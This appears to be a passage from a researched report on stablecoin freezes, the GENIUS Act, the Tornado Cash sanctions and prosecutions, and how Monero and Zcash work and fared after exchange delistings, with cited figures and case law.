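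This flexibility makes freezes faster but gives the company more discretion. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), a study of freezes recorded on the blockchain, compared 1,990 frozen USDT addresses with public records. OFAC's list contained 26 of them, and court records mentioned another 121, so the public can trace about 7 percent to a sanctions listing or a lawsuit. For USDC, it can trace 33 of 123 addresses, or 27 percent. Police requests are often confidential, so Tether may have received requests to freeze some of the addresses that have no public record, but outsiders cannot check.

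Mistaken freezes may also go undetected. Daodu warns that someone who sells cryptocurrency to a stranger may receive stolen tokens and have their own address frozen. According to Unlock Blockchain (2026), the blockchain security company BlockSec found that Tether later took only 3.6 percent of the addresses it blacklisted in 2025 off the list. The low rate could mean that the freezes were justified or that innocent holders have trouble getting their cases reviewed.

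### How much the issuers have frozen

Stablecoins were worth $316 billion in total in October 2025, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. The supply of Tether's USDT was above $180 billion in February 2026, according to Analytics Insight's *Tether Freezes US$4.2B in USDT as Crime Crackdown Grows*, and the supply of Circle's USDC was about $75 billion at the end of 2025. Those amounts are about 57 percent and 24 percent of FATF's total.

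Counts of frozen money vary with the period, blockchains and tokens they cover. The table also includes a figure from *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), published by the law firm EMM Legal.

| Reported by | Scope | Addresses | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CeFi vs. DeFi* | USDT on Ethereum, up to 2021 | 449 | Not given; Tether destroyed $44 million |
| Unlock Blockchain, from BlockSec | USDT on Ethereum and Tron, 2025 | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
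| Analytics Insight, from Elliptic | USDT and USDC, balances in late 2025 | about 5,700 | about $2.5 billion |
| *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* | USDT, value when frozen | 1,990 | $1.41 billion |
| *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* | USDC, value when frozen | 123 | $108 million |
| EMM Legal | USDT, twelve months to mid-2026 | 4,858 | $2.24 billion |
| The Paypers, from Tether | USDT, all years to October 2026 | Not given | over $7 billion |

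Tether's total is the largest partly because it counts every freeze since the company began, including tokens it has since destroyed. BlockSec found that Tether destroyed about $698 million of the USDT it froze in 2025. The total also grew from $4.2 billion in February 2026 to more than $7 billion by the end of October, and $1.57 billion of that increase came from a single theft from Binance. Tether says it has returned about $1.2 billion to victims and police by issuing new tokens.

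*StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, cites a total of more than $1 billion in frozen USDC, about ten times the figure in the table, so it is uncertain how much Circle had frozen before the Binance theft. By November 5, Circle had frozen roughly another $1.1 billion because of the theft, according to Zhang (2026), in *Circle Freezes $1.1B USDC After $6B Binance Exploit Attributed to North Korea*.

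### What share of blockchain activity uses these tokens

FATF reports that stablecoins made up 30 percent of the value that moved on blockchains in 2025. ForkLog puts stablecoin transfers in January 2026 at $10.5 trillion, of which USDC accounted for $8.3 trillion and USDT for $1.7 trillion, or about 95 percent together. If the same share held through 2025, Circle or Tether could have frozen the tokens in nearly 29 percent of all blockchain transfers by value.

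Rapid turnover inflates these figures, as it does trading volume. In January, USDC transfers were about 110 times the supply of USDC, while USDT transfers were about nine times the supply of USDT. Automated trading is a more likely explanation for the USDC figure than payments for things like rent or equipment. FATF cites an analysis in which the European Systemic Risk Board doubts how much people use stablecoins for payments, and says that data on purchases of goods remain limited.

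Stablecoins backed by ordinary currency made up 95 percent of the stablecoin market's value in October 2025, and nearly all of them track the dollar. So someone paying a supplier in dollars on a blockchain will almost always use a token that a company can freeze.

### The GENIUS Act and its rules

The US GENIUS Act, which became law on July 18, 2025, will require companies permitted to issue payment stablecoins to be able to freeze them when it takes effect on January 18, 2027. Payment stablecoins will probably include the large dollar tokens. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from the Treasury agencies FinCEN and OFAC, sets out the duties in detail.

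Under the Act, a company may issue a payment stablecoin only if it has the technology to carry out a "lawful order" and will do so. The term covers orders from a federal agency or court to seize tokens, freeze them, burn them (permanently remove them from circulation) or prevent their transfer. Issuers must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. They count as financial institutions, so they need an anti-money-laundering program, a sanctions compliance program and a way to identify their customers.

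The rule proposed by FinCEN and OFAC separates the primary market, where customers buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them, from the secondary market, which covers all other transactions, including payments between private wallets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN OFAC Proposed Rule* (2026) explains that issuers would have to investigate customers and report suspicious activity only in the primary market, but would have to block, freeze and reject transactions in the secondary market too. Circle would therefore have to be able to stop someone from spending USDC held in a private wallet, even though it would not have to know who that person is.

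The GENIUS Act's rules will come in stages. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on reserves, redemption and supervision on October 21, 2026. That rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). FinCEN and OFAC have proposed rules on those subjects that would take effect twelve months after adoption, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). If the agencies keep that delay, the Act's general duties will apply before the detailed requirements do.

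The Act applies to foreign issuers indirectly. Businesses that serve American customers may offer a foreign company's payment stablecoin only if the company meets certain requirements. Tether has created a separate token, USA₮, for the American market.

### The rules on transfers to private wallets

Governments mostly regulate private wallets through the companies that deal with them. FATF calls these wallets "unhosted" and asks countries to place duties on exchanges and other intermediaries, not on individuals. Under its Travel Rule, an intermediary that sends cryptocurrency must collect and pass on the names of the payer and payee. Apart from sanctions law, FATF's standards place no explicit duty on two people who pay each other from their own wallets.

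The European Union has more detailed rules based on the same approach. Since December 30, 2024, its regulation on information accompanying transfers has required exchanges to collect the names of both parties, even when one of them uses a private wallet. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. The regulation does not cover payments between two private wallets.

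To fill this gap, FATF's non-binding March 2026 report suggests that countries consider requiring issuers to monitor how their tokens circulate and to limit the size of transfers. It also compares deny-lists with allow-lists. Circle and Tether use deny-lists, so any address can transact until the issuer blocks it. An allow-list lets an address transact only after the issuer or a bank has identified its owner. A Swiss financial institution plans a Swiss franc stablecoin that would work only between wallets on such a list, including private wallets whose owners a bank has checked. Holders would keep their own keys but would need approval to make any payment. FATF acknowledges that this could drive away people who want privacy.

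### Tokens that nobody can freeze

The theft from Binance shows the difference a freeze function makes. On October 29, 2026, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $6.3 billion from the exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. Tether says it froze its share of the stolen tokens within half an hour. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites estimates from the analytics company TRM Labs that four issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, or 42 percent of the total, while the thieves still held ether and bitcoin worth about $2.4 billion. Investigators could see those coins on the public record but had no company to ask to freeze them.

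The one exception was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Its Security Council, a small group with emergency powers, froze about 8,400 ether, worth roughly $19 million. Ether has no issuer, but someone who holds it on a network other than Ethereum also depends on whoever can change that network's rules.

Bitcoin and ether are large enough to hold substantial sums. At the prices after the theft, about $76,400 for bitcoin and $2,180 for ether, all existing bitcoin was worth roughly $1.5 trillion and all ether about $260 billion. Their weakness as a substitute for dollars is that their prices can fall sharply. Bitcoin traded above $120,000 in early October 2025, so someone who set aside a year's rent in bitcoin then had lost more than a third of its value by the end of October 2026. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from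 Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that the theft pushed bitcoin to a six-week low and ether to a two-month low.

Crypto-backed stablecoins, of which DAI is the best known, are designed to hold a steady price without an issuer. A user might lock ether worth $150 in a smart contract and receive 100 newly created DAI, each meant to be worth a dollar. To recover the ether, the user returns the DAI and pays a fee. If the ether loses too much value, the contract sells it to cover the debt. DAI has no freeze function, but creating it ties up more money than it yields. FATF attributes about 3 percent of stablecoin activity to crypto-backed tokens. If their share of the market's value is similar, they are worth less than $10 billion.

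DAI can still depend on USDC through its collateral. Suppose 100 DAI are backed by $75 of ether and $50 of USDC. If Circle blacklisted the contract that holds the USDC, only $75 of ether would be left to back the 100 DAI. DAI's price would then probably fall below a dollar, even though nobody had frozen any DAI. A milder version happened in March 2023, when Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents, and DAI fell with it because USDC made up a large part of its collateral.

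Sky, the organization behind DAI, introduced a successor called USDS in 2024. USDS has no freeze function, but Sky's token holders could add one later by voting to change the contract.

### Has control moved to the issuers, or weakened?

In some ways an issuer is more powerful than an exchange. An exchange can freeze only what customers leave with it, whereas Circle and Tether can freeze their tokens at any address on the blockchains where they issue them. Together they issue about four-fifths of all stablecoins by value, so a government needs the cooperation of only two companies. Criminals who avoid exchanges often end up with these tokens anyway. FATF reports that North Korean launderers often convert stolen cryptocurrency into USDT because the brokers who turn it into cash usually ask for stablecoins.

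One argument that control has weakened is that a bank or exchange checks a customer before providing a service, while an issuer with a deny-list usually acts after someone else has identified an address. FATF describes this approach as "more reactive". By then the money may have gone. Of the 123 frozen USDC addresses in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, 23 held nothing and another seven held less than $1,000. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, estimates that criminals and sanctioned parties moved $154 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 84 percent of it in stablecoins, according to FATF. The $1.26 billion of USDT that Tether froze that year was about 1 percent of this stablecoin volume. The volume counts the same money each time it moves, so the share of criminal funds that Tether caught was probably higher, but it may still have been small.

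FATF suggests that Tether's mid-2025 freezes of addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards may encourage sanctioned Iranian groups to move to DAI. It adds that issuers may lose some control when other companies create versions of their tokens on additional blockchains. Sanctioned groups can sometimes spend their tokens without converting them into bank money. North Korean entities have used USDT to trade in military equipment and in copper for munitions, according to a multinational sanctions monitoring team that FATF cites.

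Whether control has grown or shrunk therefore depends on who is paying. A thief with hundreds of millions of dollars at a known address faces an issuer with more power than any exchange had, as the Binance theft showed. That case was unusually favorable to the issuers, though, because the victim was a large company that could immediately identify the missing money. Nobody makes the check that an exchange would have made when a person pays a few hundred dollars from a private wallet to rent a server, or when an AI agent pays in USDC. The issuer can stop these payments only if somebody first gives it a reason to look at the address.

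Issuers could use their power more aggressively by blocking shared programs as well as individual holders. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that if Tether blacklisted a trading pool that contained stolen USDT, this would affect everyone with money in the pool, whether or not their USDT was stolen. Depositors would rush to withdraw the pool's other tokens, and the last to do so would be left with USDT they could not move.

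## Tornado Cash: sanctions on software that runs by itself

Circle and Tether can stop a payment because they control the blacklists in their contracts. In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides the link between payer and payee, permanently gave up all control over its main contracts. In 2022 the US Treasury added those contracts to its sanctions list, where they stayed until March 2025. Economists have studied the episode closely because there was nobody the government could order to switch the program off.

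### What a mixer does

A mixer breaks the public trail between addresses by pooling many people's money. In older mixers such as Bitcoin Fog, which opened in 2011, an operator took customers' coins and sent back different ones for a fee. The operator could turn a customer away or keep the coins, and prosecutors had someone to charge. In 2024 a jury convicted Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in September 2026, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

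Tornado Cash replaces the operator with smart contracts. Each pool accepts deposits of a single size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether, so the amount doesn't identify the depositor. The depositor keeps a secret, and the contract records a scrambled form of it. To withdraw to another address, the depositor supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret matches one of the recorded deposits without revealing which one.

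If 1,000 people each have one deposit in a pool, an observer with no other information has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right person. With one depositor, the match is certain. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many others use the pool, and anything that drives some of them away leaves the rest with less privacy.

Judge Don R. Willett's 2024 opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* describes how the developers of Tornado Cash gave up control of its pools. They published the first contracts in 2019 and could initially change the pools. In 2020 they held a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became permanently unchangeable. Nobody can now add a blacklist, delete the program or seize the deposits.

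People still controlled other parts, including the website. Holders of a token called TORN could vote on optional features. A separate, changeable contract listed relayers, who charge a fee to submit users' withdrawals. The contract also passed part of that fee to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens.

### What happened after August 8, 2022

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash's website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address to its sanctions list. In November it replaced that listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer lawfully deal with any of them. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korea's Lazarus Group of hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. That was roughly all the money that had ever passed through it, and the analytics company Elliptic traced only about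 $1.5 billion to crime.

Companies reacted within days. The main websites went offline, and some centralized exchanges began blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in the contracts.

The pools kept working after the sanctions. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent. Even so, 487 addresses deposited roughly $63 million of ether between August 9 and October 1. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, stopped processing them, but other miners included them instead.

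### How far use fell

The most detailed study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors. They collected the transactions of the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the announcement.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
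|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The comparison has no unsanctioned mixer as a control, and the estimates for transactions don't adjust for the slump in cryptocurrency prices in 2022, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. The timing still points to the sanctions, because activity fell sharply at the announcement. TORN's total value also fell about 60 percent within days, from a peak of $40 million the day before the announcement, so investors apparently had not expected the sanctions.

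Brownworth and colleagues also found that the average balance of every pool except the 100-ether one was higher after the sanctions than before, and they infer that users still considered the service viable. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the earlier average includes the months in 2020 when the pools were still filling up. The study's weekly figures also show slightly more withdrawals than deposits after the sanctions, and the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, shrank.

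A later study, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), follows Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Activity on each fell by more than 90 percent within a month of the sanctions and didn't recover after the government lifted them in March 2025. The paper reports more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, over three times the New York Fed figure. Part of the gap is probably because the Fed average starts in early 2020, when few people used the service.

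The paper concludes that legal and reputational signals alone can "disable" such a tool. That is too strong, because the service still handled a few hundred transactions a week on Ethereum. The lack of recovery fits the way a mixer works, since a pool with fewer users offers less privacy and gives newcomers less reason to join. Some users may also have moved to other privacy services, which a study of a single protocol can't detect.

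### Who still put the transactions into blocks

Since September 2022, Ethereum has picked a validator at random every 12 seconds to propose the next block. Most proposers take a finished block from a specialist called a builder, usually the one who offers them the most, instead of assembling it themselves. Builders see every transaction and can leave any of them out, while proposers see only the builder's identity and the payment on offer.

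Twelve builders made about 79 percent of the blocks in the New York Fed sample. For the first year of the sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose. On August 17, 2023, a federal district court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of that month, builders accounting for 89 percent of validated blocks had begun to leave the transactions out, according to Brownworth and colleagues. From then until early December, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed went through Titan Builder, which had made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since starting that February.

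Because one builder was willing to include the transactions, refusal by nine-tenths of the market only delayed them. If a fraction *s* of blocks is open to a transaction, the average wait is 12 / *s* seconds. For Titan's share, the wait is 12 / 0.106 seconds, or a little under two minutes. If the only willing builder had made 1 percent of blocks, the wait would have been 20 minutes.

Brownworth and colleagues call this resistance fragile because it came to depend heavily on one company, Titan. Losing Titan would have weakened it, but new builders can enter the market, and a proposer can still assemble a block without a builder.

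It is less clear why some kept processing the transactions. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions brought proposers 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, the extra payments users offer for quick inclusion. The study therefore rules out profit as the motive and attributes the behavior to philosophical reasons. Some may simply not have bothered to exclude the transactions, since accepting every valid transaction requires no filter. The two largest proposers, which together proposed 40 percent of all blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did.

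The reaction was strongest among users and weakened with each step toward the blockchain. Pressure on the companies around the protocol and users' fear of penalties cut its activity by roughly three-quarters but didn't shut it down. The data can't show how much of the drop came from the missing website and how much from fear.

### Why the appeals court found nothing to block

Six users challenged the sanctions. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Another, Kevin Vitale, had started using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. The district court ruled against them in August 2023. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision.

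The case depended on the meaning of "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner has some control over a thing and can keep others away from it. Nobody can keep anyone away from the Tornado Cash pools. He noted that the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under the sanctions.

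OFAC's own regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature", and the Treasury argued that the pools were both. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user who deposits ether in a pool is the only party. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to whoever puts in a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. He read "services" to mean human effort, and considered the pools a tool for providing a service rather than a service itself.

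The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett found that the fees came from the relayer registry, which people could change, and that, unlike a patent, the pools have no owner.

The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts, and Willett took no position on whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction. OFAC can probably still sanction contracts that someone can alter, a distinction that Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) discusses. This distinction gives developers a reason to give up all control over a program, including the power to repair a bug or stop a thief, because keeping control leaves the program open to sanctions. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of uncontrollable technology and left it to Congress to update the law.

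The Treasury didn't appeal. On March 21, 2025, it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list and, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains, presented the removal as discretionary. It then told the district court that the case was moot. The court disagreed and in April permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the list as an individual.

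### Whether the developers are liable

Property law doesn't determine what a person may do. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov developed Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court reasoned that he and his colleagues had chosen to create a program that ran without controls, so they couldn't use its autonomy as an excuse. Pertsev appealed.

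Storm went on trial in Manhattan in July 2025 on three counts of conspiracy. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, prosecutors alleged that he knowingly helped criminals conceal more than $1 billion, conspired to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and kept operating Tornado Cash after the sanctions. On August 6 the jury convicted him of the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on the other two.

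In March 2026 prosecutors asked the court to retry the two undecided counts in early October, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm, who was free on bail, had asked the judge to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence.

The case for liability rests mostly on what the developers did after they gave up control of the pools. They kept a website running, promoted the service and held tokens whose value depended on its popularity. Prosecutors say they also knew thieves were using it. On this view, charging Storm punishes a business decision, as would charging the owner of an ordinary mixer who ignored criminal use. If making a core contract unchangeable were a complete defense, anyone could arrange immunity in advance.

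Storm responds that he never held customers' money and couldn't have stopped any transaction. CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes his complaint that he faces prison for a protocol he doesn't control. His supporters add that the same tool protects lawful users, and that programmers will stop publishing privacy software if they are held responsible for what strangers do with it. They can also point out that closing the website would not have shut down the pools.

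Both sides have a point. Writing and publishing the pool contracts looks like writing software, but running the main website for using them, while knowing who came through it, looks more like running a service. Storm's conviction depends on the narrower legal question of whether someone can "transmit" money without ever controlling it. FinCEN guidance from 2019 treats a supplier of anonymizing software differently from a service that accepts and passes on customers' funds. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge based on failure to register with FinCEN. They kept the part about transmitting money known to come from crime, and the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled that this part didn't require control of the funds.

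The Justice Department's policy has also shifted. An April 2025 memo from Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors not to target mixers for what their users do. That August, Matthew Galeotti, a senior official, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The department still pursued its case against Storm. The founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin program with a mixing feature that didn't hold users' coins, pleaded guilty to a similar charge in 2025 and went to prison.

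Policy statements don't bind a later administration, so developers have turned to Congress. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets, in July 2025. Under one provision, developers and service providers who can't control users' funds are not money transmitters. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced the same idea as a separate bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, in January 2026. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, objected that it would weaken the criminal law against unlicensed money transmission. The Senate had passed neither bill when prosecutors asked for Storm's retrial. Such a rule would address the offense of which the jury convicted him, but it wouldn't change the money laundering and sanctions laws behind the two undecided counts.

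## Monero and Zcash: privacy coins after exchange delistings

Tornado Cash was a separate program that hid payments on an otherwise public blockchain. Monero and Zcash are cryptocurrencies with their own blockchains and built-in privacy features. Monero, which started in 2014, hides the details of every payment. Zcash, which started in 2016, lets users choose between hidden and public payments. No issuer can freeze either coin, so governments have focused on the exchanges where people buy and sell them, and many of the largest have delisted Monero.

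### How Monero hides a payment

A Bitcoin payment shows the coins spent, the receiving address and the amount. Monero hides each of these with a different technique.

To hide the sender, a Monero wallet lists the coin it is spending together with 15 decoys, which are other people's coins from the blockchain. It adds a ring signature, which proves that the signer owns one of the 16 without revealing which one. The signature contains a marker unique to the spent coin, and the network rejects any later payment with the same marker, so nobody can spend a coin twice.

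The payer's wallet hides the receiver by using the receiver's published address to compute a new address for each payment. Only the receiver can recognize the new address and spend the money sent to it. Two payments to the same shop therefore go to addresses that look unrelated.

The blockchain records the amount of a payment in a scrambled form that can still be added and subtracted. This lets the network's computers check, without access to the actual figures, that the payment creates no new money.

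### How Zcash hides a payment, if the user wants it to

Zcash's developers added zero-knowledge proofs to Bitcoin's code, as Blockworks' *Zcash Token Transparency Filing* explains. Coins can be held at transparent addresses, which are as public as Bitcoin's, or in a shielded pool, where each coin exists only as an encrypted record. To spend a shielded coin, the wallet publishes a marker that prevents the record from being spent again, along with a proof that the record was genuine and unspent and that the amounts balance.

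Tornado Cash uses the same kind of proof as Zcash, but its users can only deposit and withdraw fixed sums, while Zcash users can pay each other any amount inside Zcash's pool. An observer trying to identify a coin spent in that pool must consider every record ever added to it, whereas a Monero payment narrows the choice to 16 possible coins.

| | Monero | Zcash, transparent | Zcash, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
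| Sender | One of 16 candidates | Public | Hidden |
| Receiver | Hidden | Public | Hidden |
| Amount | Hidden | Public | Hidden, except when coins enter or leave the pool |
| Other visible details | Time, fee, number of coins spent | Everything | Time, fee, total value in the pool |

Grayscale (2026), which sells a Zcash fund, points out that Zcash users can also share "viewing keys" to disclose the sender, receiver and amount to someone they choose, such as an auditor or regulator. Monero has a key that reveals incoming payments, but it shows spending less completely.

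When a blockchain hides amounts, someone who found a flaw in the cryptography might create coins unnoticed, a risk that public blockchains don't have. In 2018 a Zcash cryptographer discovered such a flaw, and developers fixed it before announcing it. Zcash limits the damage a flaw could do by counting the coins that enter and leave each pool, so no more can come out than went in. In July 2026 an upgrade named Ironwood retired the main shielded pool, Orchard, and replaced it with one whose design developers had verified mathematically, according to Blockworks.

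### How far researchers have traced the coins

Monero's early payments were much easier to trace than its current ones. Until March 2016, users could choose to have no decoys. A payment without decoys shows which coin it spends, so an analyst can rule that coin out wherever else it appears as a decoy. This may leave only one candidate in another payment, which identifies another spent coin. In a 2018 study of the blockchain up to early 2017, Malte Möser and colleagues could deduce the real coin in about 62 percent of the cases where the wallet had used decoys. Guessing that the newest coin was the real one worked about 80 percent of the time.

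Monero made decoys compulsory in 2016, and its developers later increased their number and changed how wallets choose them. These results therefore provide little evidence about recent payments, although older payments remain on the blockchain for anyone to analyze.

An attacker can still weaken Monero's decoys by flooding the network with their own payments, which they can then rule out as candidates. If the attacker made 10 of the 15 decoys in a payment, six candidates remain instead of 16. Monero's transaction count jumped in March 2024, and the pseudonymous researcher Rucknium estimated that, if one party sent the extra transactions, they had cut the average number of plausible candidates to 5.5.

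Monero payments can also reveal information as they travel between computers. TRM Labs' *Monero in 2025* describes research with academics which found that 14 to 15 percent of the network's reachable computers didn't behave like the standard software. Many of them were concentrated at a few hosting locations. An operator with many connections may see where a payment first appeared, which could help narrow down its origin. The research didn't establish who ran the computers or why, and TRM says it found no failure in the cryptography.

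Researchers have mostly traced Zcash through transfers between public addresses and the pool. If someone moves 12.3456 coins into the pool and 12.3456 come out an hour later, the two transfers are probably linked. In a 2018 study, George Kappos and colleagues used patterns like this, many of them left by miners and the project's founders, to rule out about 69 percent of the coins that had passed through the pool as cover for other users. Payments made entirely within the pool don't reveal their amounts.

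### The delistings and Monero's price

OKX stopped trading Monero in January 2024. On February 6 Binance announced that it would do the same on February 20, and Monero fell below $120 for the first time since November 2022, according to Forkast's *Monero sinks as Binance announces delisting*. That October, Kraken ended Monero trading for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Kraken said it had "no choice" because of regulatory changes, according to U.Today's *Monero (XMR) Delisted From This Major Exchange* (2024). FXStreet's *Monero price falls below $150 as Kraken delists XMR in Europe* reports that Monero fell about 10 percent during the day of the announcement and closed more than 6 percent down. Kraken gave customers until the end of the year to withdraw their coins and converted whatever remained into bitcoin.

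These drops could partly reflect other news. *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?* (Renwick and Gleasure, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of the Binance decision by comparing Monero with a synthetic control, a mix of other assets that moved like Monero before the event. Monero did significantly worse than the control after the decision and did not recover immediately. The study covers a single event, and OKX's withdrawal a few weeks earlier may have contributed to the gap.

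Monero's price later recovered, reaching a record $797.73 on January 14, 2026, more than six times its level after the Binance announcement, before falling 63 percent by February 6. Losing the largest exchange therefore didn't stop investors from bidding the price up. The record doesn't refute Renwick and Gleasure, though, since nobody knows what the price would have been if Binance had kept the coin.

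Two more exchanges delisted Monero in November 2026. MEXC closed its Monero futures on November 13 and its spot market four days later, according to CoinGape's *KuCoin Announces Monero (XMR) Delisting, Sets December 31 Withdrawal Deadline*. On November 26, KuCoin announced that it would end Monero spot trading on November 30. It cited its own platform policies and did not mention an order from a regulator, according to Coin Insider's *KuCoin to Delist Monero, Ending Trading and Loan Support*.

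KuCoin was more important to Monero trading than its size suggests. The German investment site AktienCheck reports in *Monero Kurs* (2026) that one trading pair there accounted for about 47 percent of all spot trading in Monero, while other sources put KuCoin's share above half. Monero fell nearly 15 percent within four hours of the announcement, on a day when bitcoin rose 2 to 3 percent. By the next day it traded at about $415, according to CryptoPotato's *Monero (XMR) Drops 15% Daily* (2026).

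KuCoin's notice explains only part of the month's losses. Monero had already slipped from about $597 in late October to roughly $510 in a general slump. Investing News Network's *Today's Crypto News* (2026) reported that bitcoin was heading for its steepest monthly drop since June 2022. At most about half of Monero's fall from $597 to $415 came after the notice.

TRM found that over a 30-day period Monero's price was about two and a half times as volatile as bitcoin's or ether's, and attributes this to low liquidity and a fragmented market. Volatility is only indirect evidence of what traders pay. The direct cost is the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. Spreads usually widen when fewer traders compete to quote prices.

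### Whether people stopped using it

Payments on Monero's blockchain don't need an exchange, and they appear to have held up better than trading. TRM reports that transaction activity in 2024 and 2025 stayed above its pre-2022 level despite dozens of delistings. It infers that most demand comes from people who want privacy and will put up with the inconvenience.

In early 2025, Chainalysis researcher Eric Jardine said in an interview that online drug markets were returning to bitcoin because Monero had become harder to get and to sell, according to ForkLog's *Darknet Markets Revert to Bitcoin Following Monero Delisting, Says Chainalysis*. The article also reports that daily Monero transactions had nearly halved in a year.

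Both accounts of the transaction count can be true, because the count could halve from its 2024 high and still exceed its 2020 level. The flood of transactions in March 2024 may also have inflated that high. The accounts of drug markets conflict more directly. TRM found that 48 percent of the markets that opened in 2025 accepted only Monero, a larger share than in earlier years. That figure counts new markets, many of which may be small, and doesn't measure how much money passes through them. Since Monero hides amounts, nobody can calculate the total from the blockchain.

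### Why Zcash kept its exchanges

KuCoin dropped Monero but kept Zcash. Zcash has transparent addresses, which Monero lacks, and an exchange that restricts customers to them can see deposits and withdrawals just as it does with bitcoin.

Investors also bought Zcash through the stock market. Its price rose from a low of $38.75 in September 2025 to $841 in August 2026, when Grayscale was seeking approval to convert its Zcash trust into an exchange-traded fund (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Zcash soars to eight-year high amid crypto rally*). The fund began trading on NYSE Arca that month. The price peaked at $1,696 in September and fell as low as $663 in November (Coin-Turk, 2026, *Zcash kasımdaki sert satışlarla yıllık kazancının büyük bölümünü sildi*). The fund still held more than $390 million on November 27.

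Someone who buys shares in the fund through a broker has given the broker their name and can't use the shares to pay anyone, so the price is a poor guide to how much people use Zcash for private payments. The amount held in shielded pools is a better guide. It was roughly 30 percent of all Zcash in November 2025, up sharply from a year earlier, while the rest sat at transparent addresses, where anyone could trace it. Even the 30 percent reflects savings more than payments, since a coin can stay in the pools for years without moving.

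### The European ban and others like it

Under the EU's MiCA regulation, a trading platform may not admit a coin with a built-in anonymizing function unless the platform can identify its holders and their transaction history. The rule took effect for exchanges at the end of 2024, two months after Kraken delisted Monero in Europe.

A stricter rule applies from July 10, 2027. Article 79 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2024, forbids banks and crypto service providers to keep anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers obscure transactions by using "anonymity-enhancing coins". The regulation defines these as coins with built-in features that make transfer information anonymous, "either systematically or optionally". Zcash's privacy features are optional, so the definition appears to include it. An exchange that allowed only transparent addresses could argue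 that its accounts obscure nothing, but no court has tested that interpretation.

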